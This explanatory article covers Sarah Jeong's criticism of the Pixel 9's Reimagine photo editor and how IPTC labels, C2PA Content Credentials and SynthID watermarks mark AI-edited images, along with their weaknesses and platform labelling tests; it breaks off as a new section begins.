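# Sarah Jeong on watermarks, metadata and content provenance for AI-edited photos

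## What Jeong said about the Pixel 9's safeguards

Sarah Jeong is a features editor at The Verge, an American technology news site, where she writes about law and technology. She trained as a lawyer and previously sat on the editorial board of The New York Times, according to *Sarah Jeong*, a profile by the writers' organisation PEN America.

In August 2024 Jeong published "No one's ready for this", an essay about Google's new phone, the Pixel 9, and in particular its Reimagine feature. Reimagine is part of Magic Editor, the AI editing tool in the Google Photos app. The user selects part of a photo and types a description of what should be there, and a generative AI model adds it, usually with matching light and shadow. Google (2024) suggested using it on grass, skies, trees and indoor decor. Jeong was concerned about what else people might type, and about how anyone who saw the picture later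 would know it had been edited.

### The marks on an edited photo

An image's provenance is the record of where it came from and what was done to it. Metadata can hold this record. It is the information stored in an image file alongside the picture, such as the date, the camera and the editing history. A watermark is part of the picture itself, and can be a visible logo in a corner or a pattern in the pixels that is too faint for people to see but that a matching detector can read.

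In August 2024 Google used both methods, on different products. It added an IPTC label to photos edited in Magic Editor, including those edited with Reimagine. The label is an unsigned metadata entry, in a format from the International Press Telecommunications Council, that marks an image as made or edited with generative AI. Google added SynthID, an invisible watermark from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, to pictures from Pixel Studio, a separate app on the same phone that generates whole images from a prompt. Google said it treated the two differently because Pixel Studio's images are entirely synthetic. 9to5Google (2025) reported that Google began adding SynthID to Reimagine edits in February 2025.

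This seems backwards if the worry is deception. The technology site Digital Trends got Pixel Studio to draw SpongeBob SquarePants as a Nazi soldier, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. That image is offensive, but nobody will mistake it for a photograph of an event. A Reimagine edit starts from a real photo, and most of the picture stays accurate.

### Jeong's verdict

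The essay opens with three test pictures: an explosion from the side of a brick building, a crashed bicycle at an intersection and a cockroach in a box of takeout. Each took less than ten seconds to make. Jeong called the results "extraordinarily convincing" in a passage that the newsletter NextDraft reprinted in *Picturing the Near Future*. The pictures had no suspicious blur or sixth finger, so the usual advice for spotting AI images was of little use.

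In the excerpts in *No one's ready for this*, a post on the legal research blog beSpacific, Jeong granted that people have used photography to deceive for as long as it has existed. But she argued that staged scenes, digital manipulation and deepfakes had been exceptions because "it took specialized knowledge and specialized tools" to make a good fake. She said the Pixel 9 gave every buyer "the easiest, breeziest user interface for top-tier lies", and she expected this to become the norm on other phones too.

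A newsroom can examine suspicious photos by hand if convincing fakes are rare. But if millions of people can make one within minutes, the marks have to work automatically, on ordinary pictures, for viewers who aren't looking for them.

Jeong thought Google's safeguards fell well short of what was needed. Edits made with Reimagine, the more alarming of the two tools, were labelled only with a line of metadata, which people can remove, and lacked the stronger SynthID mark. An industry standard for marking images, which might have let any phone or website recognise an edited photo, had stalled. The content filters meant to block harmful edits also let worrying prompts through.

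Jeong's complaint that the metadata can be removed is the hardest to dispute. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google DeepMind's own later paper on its watermark, describes removal as a weakness even of the more elaborate metadata in the industry standard, and a plain IPTC label is unlikely to be any harder to remove.

The complaint that the standard had "stalled" was fair for Google's phones in 2024, but it stopped being so with the next model, the Pixel 10. The leading candidate in 2024 was C2PA, the open technical standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its records, called Content Credentials, carry a digital signature so that software can detect later changes to the record or the picture. Google had announced in February 2024 that it would join the effort, and it was already bringing the standard to Search, Ads and YouTube. But when Google Photos began to tell users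 about AI edits that October, PetaPixel's *Google Photos to Show When an Image Was Edited With AI* (2024) pointed out that the notice still relied on IPTC metadata, which gave no history of the edits. Google later announced that the Pixel 10's camera app attaches Content Credentials to its photos.

Jeong also thought Google understood perfectly well what it was doing to photography. She cited a Wired interview in which the Pixel camera's group product manager said that the editing tool helps people "create the moment that is the way you remember it". The remark may also help explain the weak labels, since a company that regards an edit as a better memory has less reason to put a warning on it, but this is a guess.

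Better labels would not have resolved Jeong's concerns. She wrote that journalists were already "scrutinizing the details and provenance of every image", but she thought the coming change went deeper than that routine suspicion. *Our Changing Assumptions About Photography*, on the blog Pixel Envy, quoted a passage about her larger fear, that people would start to assume any photo is fake. *Google's AI photo tools may be too easy and too good* (2024), on Six Colors, a site about Apple, agreed with her and went further, arguing that Apple would be wiser to stay out of the market altogether.

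### What The Verge's reviewers put into photos

Much of the evidence came from Jeong's colleagues. Allison Johnson described a week of testing Pixel 9 and 9 Pro review phones in a companion Verge article, *Google's AI 'Reimagine' tool helped us add wrecks, disasters, and corpses*. She and a couple of colleagues added car wrecks, smoking bombs in public places, drug paraphernalia and sheets that appeared to cover bloody corpses to photos.

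One of those colleagues, Chris Welch, made many of the test images and posted a set of them on the social network Threads, including pictures of helicopter crashes and bombs on train station platforms. He estimated the time needed at about five seconds. Daring Fireball's *The 'Reimagine' Feature on Google's New Pixel 9 Phones* (2024) quoted his thread, in which he wrote that the pictures came straight out of Google Photos, with no touching up in Photoshop or Lightroom.

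Jeong gave her own list that November, in an interview for Marketplace's public radio segment *In the era of AI, photos aren't what they used to be* (2024). The team had put a helicopter crash in a stream, a car crash at an intersection, a bomb in a subway and an alligator in a deli. She said the alligator "looked great", though its shadow was perhaps a little off. She conceded that some of the pictures would not have fooled a careful viewer, but a lot of them would have.

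The team had also added potholes to a street. This edit is the most mundane on the list, but it may be the most awkward for Google. A filter can look for bombs and corpses, but there is no obvious reason to block a pothole, so a label is the only safeguard left if someone sends the photo to a city with a claim for a damaged wheel.

Reimagine would not alter people. Johnson could select only nonhuman objects or parts of a scene, and the YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee found that it would not change how people looked but would "happily add objects to the background". Google also filtered the prompts. Johnson reported that getting some of the worst results past the filters took effort, and she acknowledged that this broke Google's rules. Welch, however, called his prompts "surprisingly straightforward".

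The tests showed that a few reviewers using ordinary retail features could get convincing pictures of bombings and fatal accidents within a week. They don't show how often the filters worked, because nobody at The Verge published how many prompts Reimagine refused and how many it accepted, and reviewers naturally show their most striking results. The tests are still enough for Jeong's argument, which never depended on the filters failing most of the time.

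She told Marketplace that the Pixel also lacked safeguards that other phones had. She did not name them. Samsung's phones, at least, put a watermark on AI-edited pictures.

The most concrete point about the label also comes from Johnson's article. She wrote that a photo edited with Reimagine has no watermark or other obvious sign, "just a tag in the metadata", and that taking a screenshot is enough to remove the tag. This requires no special software or knowledge, and people often share screenshots of photos without meaning to hide anything.

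She and her colleagues then tested the label by uploading one Reimagine picture to an Instagram story, which they quickly took down. Meta, which owns Instagram, did not automatically tag the picture as AI-generated. A single upload is poor evidence of how often Instagram missed AI edits, especially since its labels were erratic that summer. In the same weeks, Indicator, a newsletter about digital deception, had to correct its own survey of Instagram posts because some "AI info" labels that were missing on the website appeared in the iPhone app. Still, a viewer of her story would have had no warning, even though the label was presumably still in the file when it left the phone.

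### Google's reply

When Johnson asked Google for comment, company spokesperson Alex Moriconi replied in a statement that Pixel Studio and Magic Editor were creative tools designed to "respect the intent of user prompts", so they "may create content that may offend" when a user asks for it. Moriconi added that "it's not anything goes" and that Google had policies and terms of service on what it allowed, as well as guardrails against abuse. Some prompts could "challenge these tools' guardrails", Moriconi said, and the company would keep refining them.

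MacRumors' *Google's Pixel AI Image Creation and Editing Tools Are Kind of Terrifying* (2024) noted that Google gave Digital Trends much the same answer about its Pixel Studio cartoons. The answer suits the cartoons better, because it treats the danger as offensive content, and the fake pothole isn't offensive. Johnson's main complaint was that people had no robust way to identify such edits once they were online. She also didn't put much faith in the terms of service, since people with the worst intentions won't care about them.

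Moriconi did tell Johnson which products carried SynthID. Google told the photography site PetaPixel that Magic Editor's metadata followed the press council's guidance for tagging AI edits, and that the company would "continue to fine-tune our approach for adding transparency around edits."

In November, Jeong told Marketplace that Google had repeated its commitment to safeguards and responsibility, but "we just haven't gotten a really head on response". This seems a little unfair to Google about labels, because by then Google Photos had started to display the AI notice it had lacked in August. She had a point on her larger argument, about what happens to trust when anyone can edit photos with AI, because neither of Google's August statements addresses it.

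### Two other critics

PetaPixel had reached a similar verdict to Jeong's from a photographer's perspective. In *Google's Lack of AI Transparency in the Pixel 9 Pro*, it called the missing disclosure "downright dangerous". Its staff had noticed almost as soon as they got the phone that an edited picture had no watermark and no mention of AI in its "info" tab. PetaPixel considered Samsung's AI watermark "a weak effort", but better than nothing.

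The article overreached in places. It complained that Google did not appear to be adding any transparency, though it acknowledged the company's claim that it changed the metadata. The label did exist. Android Authority had earlier found the AI tag in a Magic Editor picture from the previous phone, the Pixel 8 Pro, but only by uploading the file to a web tool that the press council provides. PetaPixel also took Johnson's Instagram test to mean that Google's metadata, unlike Adobe's, lacked whatever Instagram checks for. That may be right, but one upload cannot rule out that Instagram received a label and failed to act on it.

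PetaPixel's remaining complaint is about visibility. Johnson had shown that the label was easy to lose, but in PetaPixel's experience, even an intact label didn't help someone looking at the photo on the phone that made it.

Indicator's writer had not handled the phone and worked from demonstrations, including The Verge's. The writer was more interested in how people would use the fakes. Someone could add hateful graffiti to a house, put ballot boxes in a ditch, or damage a parked car in a photo and demand money from its owner. The writer also saw a problem for fact-checkers, who often confirm a picture's location by comparing street signs, landmarks and weather with outside records. A Reimagine edit can add a fake explosion while leaving all those details genuine and the location correct.

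Jeong had predicted that even the silliest disputes would turn into courtroom battles over the reputation of witnesses and corroborating evidence. The newsletter Indicator published a calmer view of the courts. Ben Sobel of Cornell told it that the legal system was probably ready, because witnesses have always been able to lie and the penalties for lying will cover fabricated images too. Courts also already ask who has held a piece of evidence since it was collected. Sobel and Jeong disagree less than it seems, because he considers this kind of checking normal in court, while she objects to needing it for everyday pictures.

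Indicator went further than Jeong or PetaPixel in proposing remedies. It said Google should use geo-fencing, a location-based restriction, to keep people from using Reimagine around police stations, places of worship, schools and polling places. It didn't specify whether the phone would check where the photo was taken or where its owner is during editing. If the phone checked the owner's location, the owner could avoid the restriction by editing the picture later at home.

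The other demand was that Google make the AI label visible and hard to remove, and that the label stay with the photo through email, messaging apps and social networks. This would address both Johnson's complaint and PetaPixel's. Google could not do all of this alone, because every service the photo passes through would have to preserve and show the label, and Google doesn't own most of them.

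## Metadata labels and signed Content Credentials

### The IPTC label

When someone saves a Reimagine edit, Google Photos writes the AI label into a metadata field called Digital Source Type. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) defines this field, along with older ones for captions, copyright and the creator's name, and publishes a fixed list of terms for it. Google uses two of these terms, according to IPTC. It labels photos that a model has altered "Edited with Generative AI", stored in the file as compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia, and pictures that a model made from scratch "Created using Generative AI".

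Any program that reads photo metadata can read the field, and many can also write to it. Nothing ties the label to the picture or to Google, so anyone can delete it or swap in a different term, and the file will show no sign of the change. Google's short help page *Learn about information stored on your photos* warns three times that people can change this metadata.

Jeong complained that the label is easy to remove, but it is just as easy to add. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photo of a police beating could write "Edited with Generative AI" into the file, and the entry would look exactly like Google's.

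Suppose someone uses Reimagine to add a pothole to a photo of their street. The saved file contains the label, and still has it if they email the file to the city. Johnson found that a screenshot loses the label. The phone copies only what is on the display into a new file with new metadata, so a social network that receives the screenshot has no label to detect.

If someone uploads the original file of an AI-edited photo, its metadata label reaches the social network's servers. But *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that some networks remove metadata during upload. Viewers then get a warning only if the network reads the label before removing it and adds its own notice.

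Google's first improvement, in October 2024, affected only its own app. Fisher (2024) announced in *More transparency for AI edits in Google Photos* that the app would show the label next to the file name, location and backup status. Files edited with Reimagine already had the label, so this added nothing to them. Google also began to use IPTC metadata for some composites made without generative AI, such as Best Take, which blends group shots taken close together in time.

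The change addressed PetaPixel's complaint that the phone itself gave no sign of the edit. It did little for people who see the picture elsewhere, and PetaPixel pointed out that most photos published online are outside Google Photos. A Google spokesperson then told the site that Meta's systems would detect the IPTC label and show an "AI Info" notice. Johnson's single Instagram upload had suggested otherwise, but in March 2026 IPTC concluded from Indicator's tests that Instagram seemed to check the metadata field that holds this label, which supports the spokesperson's claim.

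### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials also store their record in the image file, but they add a digital signature. The app first records how the image was made, for example that a camera captured it or an AI tool edited it. It then computes a hash of the image data, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data changes at all. It adds the hash to the record and signs the result with a private key, which is a secret number. The file also carries a certificate from a recognised authority confirming whose key it is. C2PA calls the signed package a manifest.

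For a picture x with record r, the app computes the hash h = H(x) and the signature s = Sign(r, h). A program that later opens a picture x′ accepts it only if H(x′) matches the h in the record and s is valid for r and h. It checks s with the public key in the certificate, and it also checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts.

This makes forgery much harder than with the IPTC label. If a forger changes the picture, the hashes no longer match. Changing the record, or the hash inside it, makes the signature invalid. The forger could sign everything again with a new key, but would need a certificate for that key from a trusted authority.

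If someone edits a signed photo in Google Photos, the app adds to the photo's recorded history and signs it again. Google displays the most recent signer first, in a line such as "Info by Google LLC".

Apps sign Content Credentials but do not encrypt them, so anyone can read the record, which is desirable in a label. The signature lets software detect changes to the record but doesn't prevent them, and if someone deletes the whole manifest, there is nothing left to check. Press accounts often overstate this protection. Android Authority described the metadata as "encrypted and signed", and The Washington Post called it "tamperproof".

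### The Pixel 10 and Pixel 11

Google built this system into the Pixel 10, which it announced in August 2025. Lynch and Hanna (2025) explained in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the phone's camera app attaches Content Credentials to every JPEG photo it takes, with or without AI. They wrote that the phone creates and stores the signing keys in the Titan M2, a security chip designed to resist key extraction. Before Google issues a certificate for a key, its servers use evidence from the hardware to check that the request comes from a registered app on a genuine phone with an approved version of Android. They also check how recent the phone's security patches are.

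The phone uses each key for only one image. If one key signed all of a person's photos, anyone could compare the keys and link an anonymous photo to one posted under the person's real name.

Certificates expire, so a viewer's program needs evidence that the app signed the photo while the certificate was still valid. Devices normally get a signed time-stamp from a server for this. The Pixel 10 can produce one offline, using a protected clock that the user cannot set. The clock synchronises when the phone is online and keeps time afterwards as long as the phone stays on.

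The camera app reached Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating C2PA's certification programme defined at the time. But Lynch and Hanna claimed this rating only for the camera app, and Reimagine is in Google Photos.

The Google Photos mobile app adds Content Credentials whenever someone saves an AI edit, even if the original photo had none. Google describes this as the app's general behavior, so a Reimagine edit made on a Pixel 9 today should get signed credentials too. Content Credentials aren't available in the web version of Google Photos.

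IPTC found that the Pixel 10 stored its AI label, the Digital Source Type value, in the C2PA manifest but not in the ordinary IPTC field, where older software reads it. Google, however, had presented Content Credentials as an addition to the existing IPTC metadata on AI edits, so some edits may have the label in both places. Instagram still seemed to ignore C2PA in March 2026, so it might have been less likely to label an edit with only the manifest than an edit from the older phone.

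The Pixel 11, which Google launched in August 2026, presumably keeps the 2025 design for Content Credentials. *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) announced a new security chip, the Titan M3, but nothing new for Content Credentials. *7 can't-miss updates from our Pixel 11 launch* (Zack) didn't include them among the highlights either.

Google had announced a larger change that May in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. The company said its Gemini app could now check Content Credentials, and that Search and Chrome would follow within months. It also promised credentials for video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10. It mentioned only video for the Pixel 8 and 9, so the phone Jeong wrote about apparently still doesn't sign ordinary photos.

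### Deleting and forging credentials

Android Authority's *It's surprisingly easy to remove Google's digital AI watermark* (2025) describes attempts to delete and fake the credentials on a Pixel 10 Pro. The headline is misleading, since Content Credentials are metadata, not a watermark. Deleting them was easy. The reviewer's first attempt wiped all the metadata, which looks suspicious because a real photo normally has at least a date and a camera model. A later attempt removed only the Content Credentials from a long zoom shot that the phone had sharpened with generative AI and marked "Edited with AI tools". Afterwards, neither Google Photos nor C2PA's public checking site showed any sign of AI.

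Faking Content Credentials was harder. The reviewer took a real photo, edited it with Magic Editor and swapped the credentials of the two versions. The hashes no longer matched the images, so Google Photos reported the media information as "missing, modified, or unrecognized", and the checking site reported tampering.

Android Authority suggested that a missing record could be a clue, since every photo from a Pixel 10 should have one. This works only for viewers who know which phones sign their photos, and only if nobody has changed the camera model recorded in the photo's ordinary metadata. To other viewers, a photo without credentials looks like the great majority of photos, which never had any. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a manifest "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent".

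So signing is a good answer to forging and no answer at all to stripping, and Jeong's complaint about removal still stands.

The reviewer's favourable result is limited because the reviewer tried only simple methods. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the standard's protocols, tested real products, and concluded that C2PA did not achieve the security goals it claimed. Its most worrying example is a Nikon camera that someone used to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's checking tool still accepted the signature, while another tool rejected it. The standard doesn't require checking tools to look for revoked certificates.

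They also found that attackers could replace time-stamps without detection. On the Pixel 10 Pro, the signature does not cover the location data, so they could give a photo a false location and the checking tool displayed it without a warning. The standard allows these gaps so that people can later remove a location for privacy. A photo of a real explosion could therefore keep a valid signature after someone changed its location to another city.

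Certification also provides less assurance than it sounds like it does. Golaszewski and colleagues reported that it is based largely on companies' statements about their own products, and that nobody examines the source code. They advised against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence.

I don't think these attacks make signed Content Credentials as weak as the IPTC label, which anyone can rewrite in seconds. Most of the attacks take real skill, and stricter checking software would stop some. The Pixel 10 Pro and a January 2026 version of the standard had already adopted some of the team's suggestions, but the next version, in April, addressed none of the rest.

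### What a valid signature cannot show

The person with the fake pothole can also open the edited picture on a good monitor and photograph the screen with a Pixel 10, which requires no attack on the cryptography. The camera app will hash and sign the new photo as usual, and Google Photos will display "Media captured with a camera", which is true of the new photo.

Glare or a visible pixel grid might reveal that the photo was taken of a screen, but a patient person can avoid both. This is worse than a screenshot, which leaves the fake with no label, because photographing the screen gives the fake a genuine record that makes it look more trustworthy than an ordinary photo.

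Better keys would not help, because the signature covers the file, not the scene in front of the camera. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) says more generally that verification can show that a signed statement hasn't changed, but not that the scene is true or the record is complete. A staged accident would also pass verification, as would an old flood photo with a new caption. Google tells users that Content Credentials don't show whether a photo is real or fake.

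A cruder trick is to paste the Content Credentials logo onto a picture that has no credentials. This would fool only people who trust the logo without opening the record, which may be most people.

### What social networks do with the labels

Content Credentials can inform viewers only if viewers can see them, which has rarely been the case on social networks. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) reported a test with one clip from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The reporters confirmed that the clip had Content Credentials and posted it to eight platforms with default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that they had to click to see.

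Larger tests than this single clip also found many gaps. That same month, the newsletter Indicator published an audit of 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms had correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Some failures occurred because platforms read different labels. IPTC found that LinkedIn seemed to read C2PA but not the IPTC field, the reverse of Instagram. Pinterest read both, but couldn't handle the more complex C2PA records that Google writes.

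In the most recent test, from September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues asked ten AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down the street (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). Not every tool could make both, so they got 17 files, 15 of which carried a machine-readable AI mark. They posted the files from an empty account, and after 24 hours the platforms had automatically labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

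| Platform | Labelled in the test by Indicator, March 2026 | Labelled in the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

Instagram's jump is large, but the two tests used different tools and the second was small, so it is hard to say how much Instagram itself improved. Instagram and YouTube also put some labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away, where they are easy to miss.

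Google's results were better than the totals suggest. The image and video from its Gemini model got a label on every platform where the researchers posted them. Both files had IPTC-style metadata, Content Credentials, a SynthID watermark and a visible mark, so it isn't clear which of these the platforms detected. Both were also wholly synthetic, and none of these tests used a Reimagine-style edit of a real photo.

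Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts, where the platforms allowed it, and checked what was left in the files. Most of the metadata was gone, but the marks that Google's and OpenAI's own detectors look for had generally survived. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI labels back into the files. If someone saves a labelled picture from one of the other platforms and posts it elsewhere, the copy will usually lack the metadata that could have triggered a label there.

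The companies have promised to do better. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (The News International, 2026). *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in November X was testing a broader system of automatic AI labels. Google also announced in May that Instagram would start labeling photos that carry a camera's Content Credentials, including those from Pixel phones. The label would show Instagram users that a Pixel photo came from a camera, but it could also appear on a photograph of a screen.

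## The SynthID watermark

SynthID is a watermark in the image itself, unlike the IPTC label and the Content Credentials, which are lost when someone takes a screenshot of a Reimagine edit. Google DeepMind announced SynthID in August 2023, a year before Jeong's essay. Google was already using it on Pixel Studio's images when Jeong complained that Reimagine lacked it.

### An encoder and a decoder

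SynthID consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. After an AI model generates an image, the encoder adjusts the pixel values by amounts too small for people to notice. The decoder later scores a picture, and SynthID reports a watermark if the score is above a set threshold. The decoder doesn't need the original image or the prompt, so people can use it to check a photo from a stranger even though they have nothing to compare it with.

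DeepMind trained the two networks together. In the notation of *SynthID-Image*, x is an image, f(x) is the same image after the encoder has marked it, and g is the decoder, which should answer +1 for a marked image and −1 for an unmarked one. The letter τ stands for an everyday change such as cropping or compression. Training looks for networks that give

g(τ(f(x))) = +1 and g(τ(x)) = −1

as often as possible, while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε. Here d measures how different two images look to a person, and ε is the largest difference DeepMind will accept.

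The SynthID watermark can survive a screenshot. A screenshot copies the pixels on the display, including the encoder's tiny adjustments, but often rescales or compresses them. DeepMind trained the networks on images that had gone through similar changes, so they learned a pattern that the decoder can usually still read.

The encoder works on finished images, whichever model made them. DeepMind chose this design so that one watermark could cover all of Google's image models, including future ones. Google could therefore add SynthID to Reimagine without rebuilding the editing model, so the watermark's design probably doesn't explain why Reimagine lacked it in August 2024.

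With this design, Google can improve the decoder at any time, but it can't strengthen the watermark on a picture already in circulation.

### What an invisible mark gives up

A stronger watermark survives more damage to the image, but people are more likely to see it. The watermark can also carry a payload, a hidden string of bits that might identify the model or company behind the image. A longer payload is harder to recover from a damaged image. DeepMind therefore had to balance invisibility, robustness and payload length. It gave invisibility a lot of weight because the teams that build image models don't want a watermark to spoil their results.

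To test for visible traces, DeepMind staff looked at original and marked images side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The goal was for them to do about as well as chance. Outside raters had a more realistic task: they saw one image at a time and looked for flaws. StegaStamp, an older research watermark, survived noise and loss of quality very slightly better than DeepMind's mark, but raters found more visible flaws in its images than in those of any other method.

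Plain images, such as logos in two flat colours or smooth gradients, are the hardest to watermark because they have little texture to hide a signal in. DeepMind notes that a watermarking system can leave nearly uniform images unmarked.

### Reimagine and small edits

On 6 February 2025, about six months after Jeong's essay, Google announced the change she had wanted. Google Photos would start adding the SynthID watermark to Reimagine edits that week, according to Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025). People could check for the watermark with "About this image", a feature in Circle to Search and Google Lens, according to Li's *Pixel 9 'Reimagine' images adding AI watermark*.

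The same announcement warned that some edits "may be too small for SynthID to label and detect", such as a change to the colour of a small flower in the background.

Google did not explain why, but the reason is probably that the encoder can spread its signal over every pixel of a wholly generated image, while most of the pixels in a Reimagine edit come from the camera. Google also did not say whether it marks the whole saved photo or only the changed part. The warning makes much more sense if it marks only the changed part, because otherwise the size of the edit would hardly matter.

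A simplified model shows how much harder a watermark is to detect when it covers only a small part of a photo. Suppose each marked pixel gives the detector a small amount of evidence δ, and each pixel also adds random noise of size σ. Over N marked pixels, the evidence adds up to Nδ, but the noise grows only to σ√N because much of it cancels out, so the signal-to-noise ratio is √N × δ/σ. If an edit covers 1% of the photo and the detector can examine only that area, the ratio is a tenth of what it would be for a fully marked image. If the detector has to add up the whole photo, the ratio falls to a hundredth, because the other 99% of the pixels add noise but no evidence. SynthID's decoder is a neural network and doesn't just add up pixels, but a small edit gives it the same shortage of evidence.

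Resizing makes this worse, because a flower 40 pixels across in a photo 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to about five pixels when the photo is reduced to 512 pixels wide. Petals of a single flat colour also have little texture to hide the mark in.

The flower in Google's example is harmless, but an equally small edit can be important. The Verge's reviewers added drug paraphernalia to their photos, and a syringe on a table may take up no more space than the flower. The fake pothole is bigger, so it has a better chance of getting a readable mark, but Google gave no minimum size. DeepMind's paper, published eight months after the announcement, still listed "fractional watermarks" among the subjects that needed more work.

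### How well the mark survives

In that October 2025 paper, DeepMind also tested SynthID-O, a version of the watermark that Google offers to partner companies. SynthID-O puts a 136-bit payload into a 512-by-512-pixel image. DeepMind compared it with seven other watermarks on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for computer vision research. DeepMind chose photographs because it considered realistic images the most likely source of misinformation.

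The researchers applied 30 ordinary changes to the photos, including crops, rotations, colour filters, added noise, compression and overlaid text or logos, as well as combinations of changes. In one set of tests they varied the strength of each change at random, and in another they used the most severe setting.

They measured the true positive rate, the share of marked images that the detector correctly reports as marked. A detector could score 100% by flagging everything, so they first set each method's threshold so that its false positive rate, averaged over the most severe changes, was 0.1%, or one false alarm per 1,000 unmarked images. The next best method overall was WAM, an open-source watermark from Meta.

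| Change to the image | SynthID-O, true positive rate | WAM, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All changes, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All changes, most severe | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Crops, rotations and similar, most severe | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Combined changes, most severe | 98.06% | 55.96% |

With the most severe changes, SynthID-O missed 28 of every 10,000 marked images, and WAM missed 1,663. The payload was more fragile. Under the same conditions, the decoder read 98.07% of the bits correctly, leaving two or three wrong bits in an average 136-bit payload. DeepMind trained the networks to detect the mark separately from reading the payload, so a detector can still find a watermark when its owner can't be identified.

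These are very good results for a mark that covers the whole picture. They don't settle the question about Reimagine, because DeepMind marked every photo in full. WAM can mark separate areas within an image, but DeepMind's comparison with it did not use that ability.

In the social network test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, Google's and OpenAI's marks generally survived uploading too, but those files were wholly synthetic.

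All of this concerns accidental damage. DeepMind says that perfect security against deliberate removal is impossible, and that it tried to make such attacks difficult and expensive.

### The public detector

An invisible watermark is useless to a viewer without a detector, and Google was slow to provide a general one. It gave a first version to journalists and researchers in May 2025. That November, Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that anyone could upload an image to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI had made it. Google opened the full SynthID Detector website to the public on 7 October 2026.

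Constantin (2026) reports in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that the website recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and that Google said Apple would follow "soon". The October list does not include the voice company ElevenLabs, which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had also named as an adopter in May (The National, 2026). Meta has a separate checker for its own images. Reuters found in July that it missed some of them after cropping (Constantin, 2026).

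Gemini recognises only watermarks from Google's own tools, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. Someone who asks Gemini about a picture from ChatGPT may therefore learn only that it has no Google watermark, even though the website would find OpenAI's. The website requires an account with Google, Apple or OpenAI. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that a Google representative confirmed there was no other way to use it.

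By October, Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos, up from about 100 billion in May, an increase of more than half a billion a day. Its checking tools in Search, Gemini and Chrome handled just over one million requests a day, or roughly one for every 500 new marks. People probably check very few of the marked images, though the figures are rounded and leave out any checks that social networks run themselves.

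The website's terms also forbid bulk checking by software, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). A clerk who doubts one pothole photo could upload it, but the city couldn't use the website to screen every claim automatically.

### What the two results mean

If the website shows "Watermark detected", an AI tool that uses SynthID probably made or edited the file. Simons wrote that a watermark "almost guarantees that a media file was generated by AI", which is too strong for Reimagine. A genuine photo of a police beating could get the same result as an image of an invented beating if someone used Reimagine to replace the grey sky.

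It would help if the detector showed which part of a picture had the watermark. In its May 2025 announcement, *SynthID Detector*, Google promised that the portal would highlight the parts most likely to be watermarked. But according to the help text that Rijo described, the public website does this only for segments of video and audio. For an image, it reports only whether there is a watermark.

"Watermark not detected" means the detector found no confident signal. Google warns that this doesn't rule out AI. The image may come from a company that doesn't use SynthID, or from a tool that adopted it after the image was made. Heavy editing may also have damaged the watermark. With Reimagine, the edit may have been too small. The Verge's test pictures from August 2024 should all produce this result, because Reimagine did not add the watermark then.

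An example with invented shares shows how different the two results are. Suppose people check 1,000,000 images, of which 100,000 are AI images with the mark, 100,000 are AI images without it, and 800,000 are real photos. Suppose the detector finds 99.72% of the marks and wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked images, as SynthID-O did in the most severe tests. These are not the public detector's rates, which Rijo could not find in Google's material.

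| Images checked | Number | Detected | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with the mark | 100,000 | 99,720 | 280 |
| AI, without the mark | 100,000 | 100 | 99,900 |
| Real photos | 800,000 | 800 | 799,200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100,620 | 899,380 |

Of the 100,620 positive results, 99,720 are correct, or about 99%. That percentage depends on marked images being fairly common. If only 1,000 of the million images had the mark, the detector would find about 997 of them and raise about 999 false alarms, so about half of its positive results would be wrong.

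The clean results are much less reliable, because about 11% of them (100,180 images) are AI images. Before the check, 20% of the images were AI, so a clean result is some evidence that a photo is real, but it isn't proof.

Even a perfect detector would barely change the share, leaving it at about 11%, because only 280 of those AI images had a mark that the detector missed. If half of the unmarked AI images came from companies that then adopted SynthID, the share would fall to about 6%.

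## Whether proof of origin can preserve trust in photos

Jeong's deeper worry is about what people assume before they check a photo, so it would remain even if every label and watermark worked perfectly. She called the photograph "a shortcut to reality, to knowing things" in a passage that the blog onfocus (2024) reprinted. Most people alive today grew up believing photos unless they had a reason to doubt them. Jeong expected people to doubt photos by default once anyone could make a convincing fake, so that those who took honest photos would have to prove that their photos were real.

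This can do harm even when nobody has faked anything.

### A real crowd

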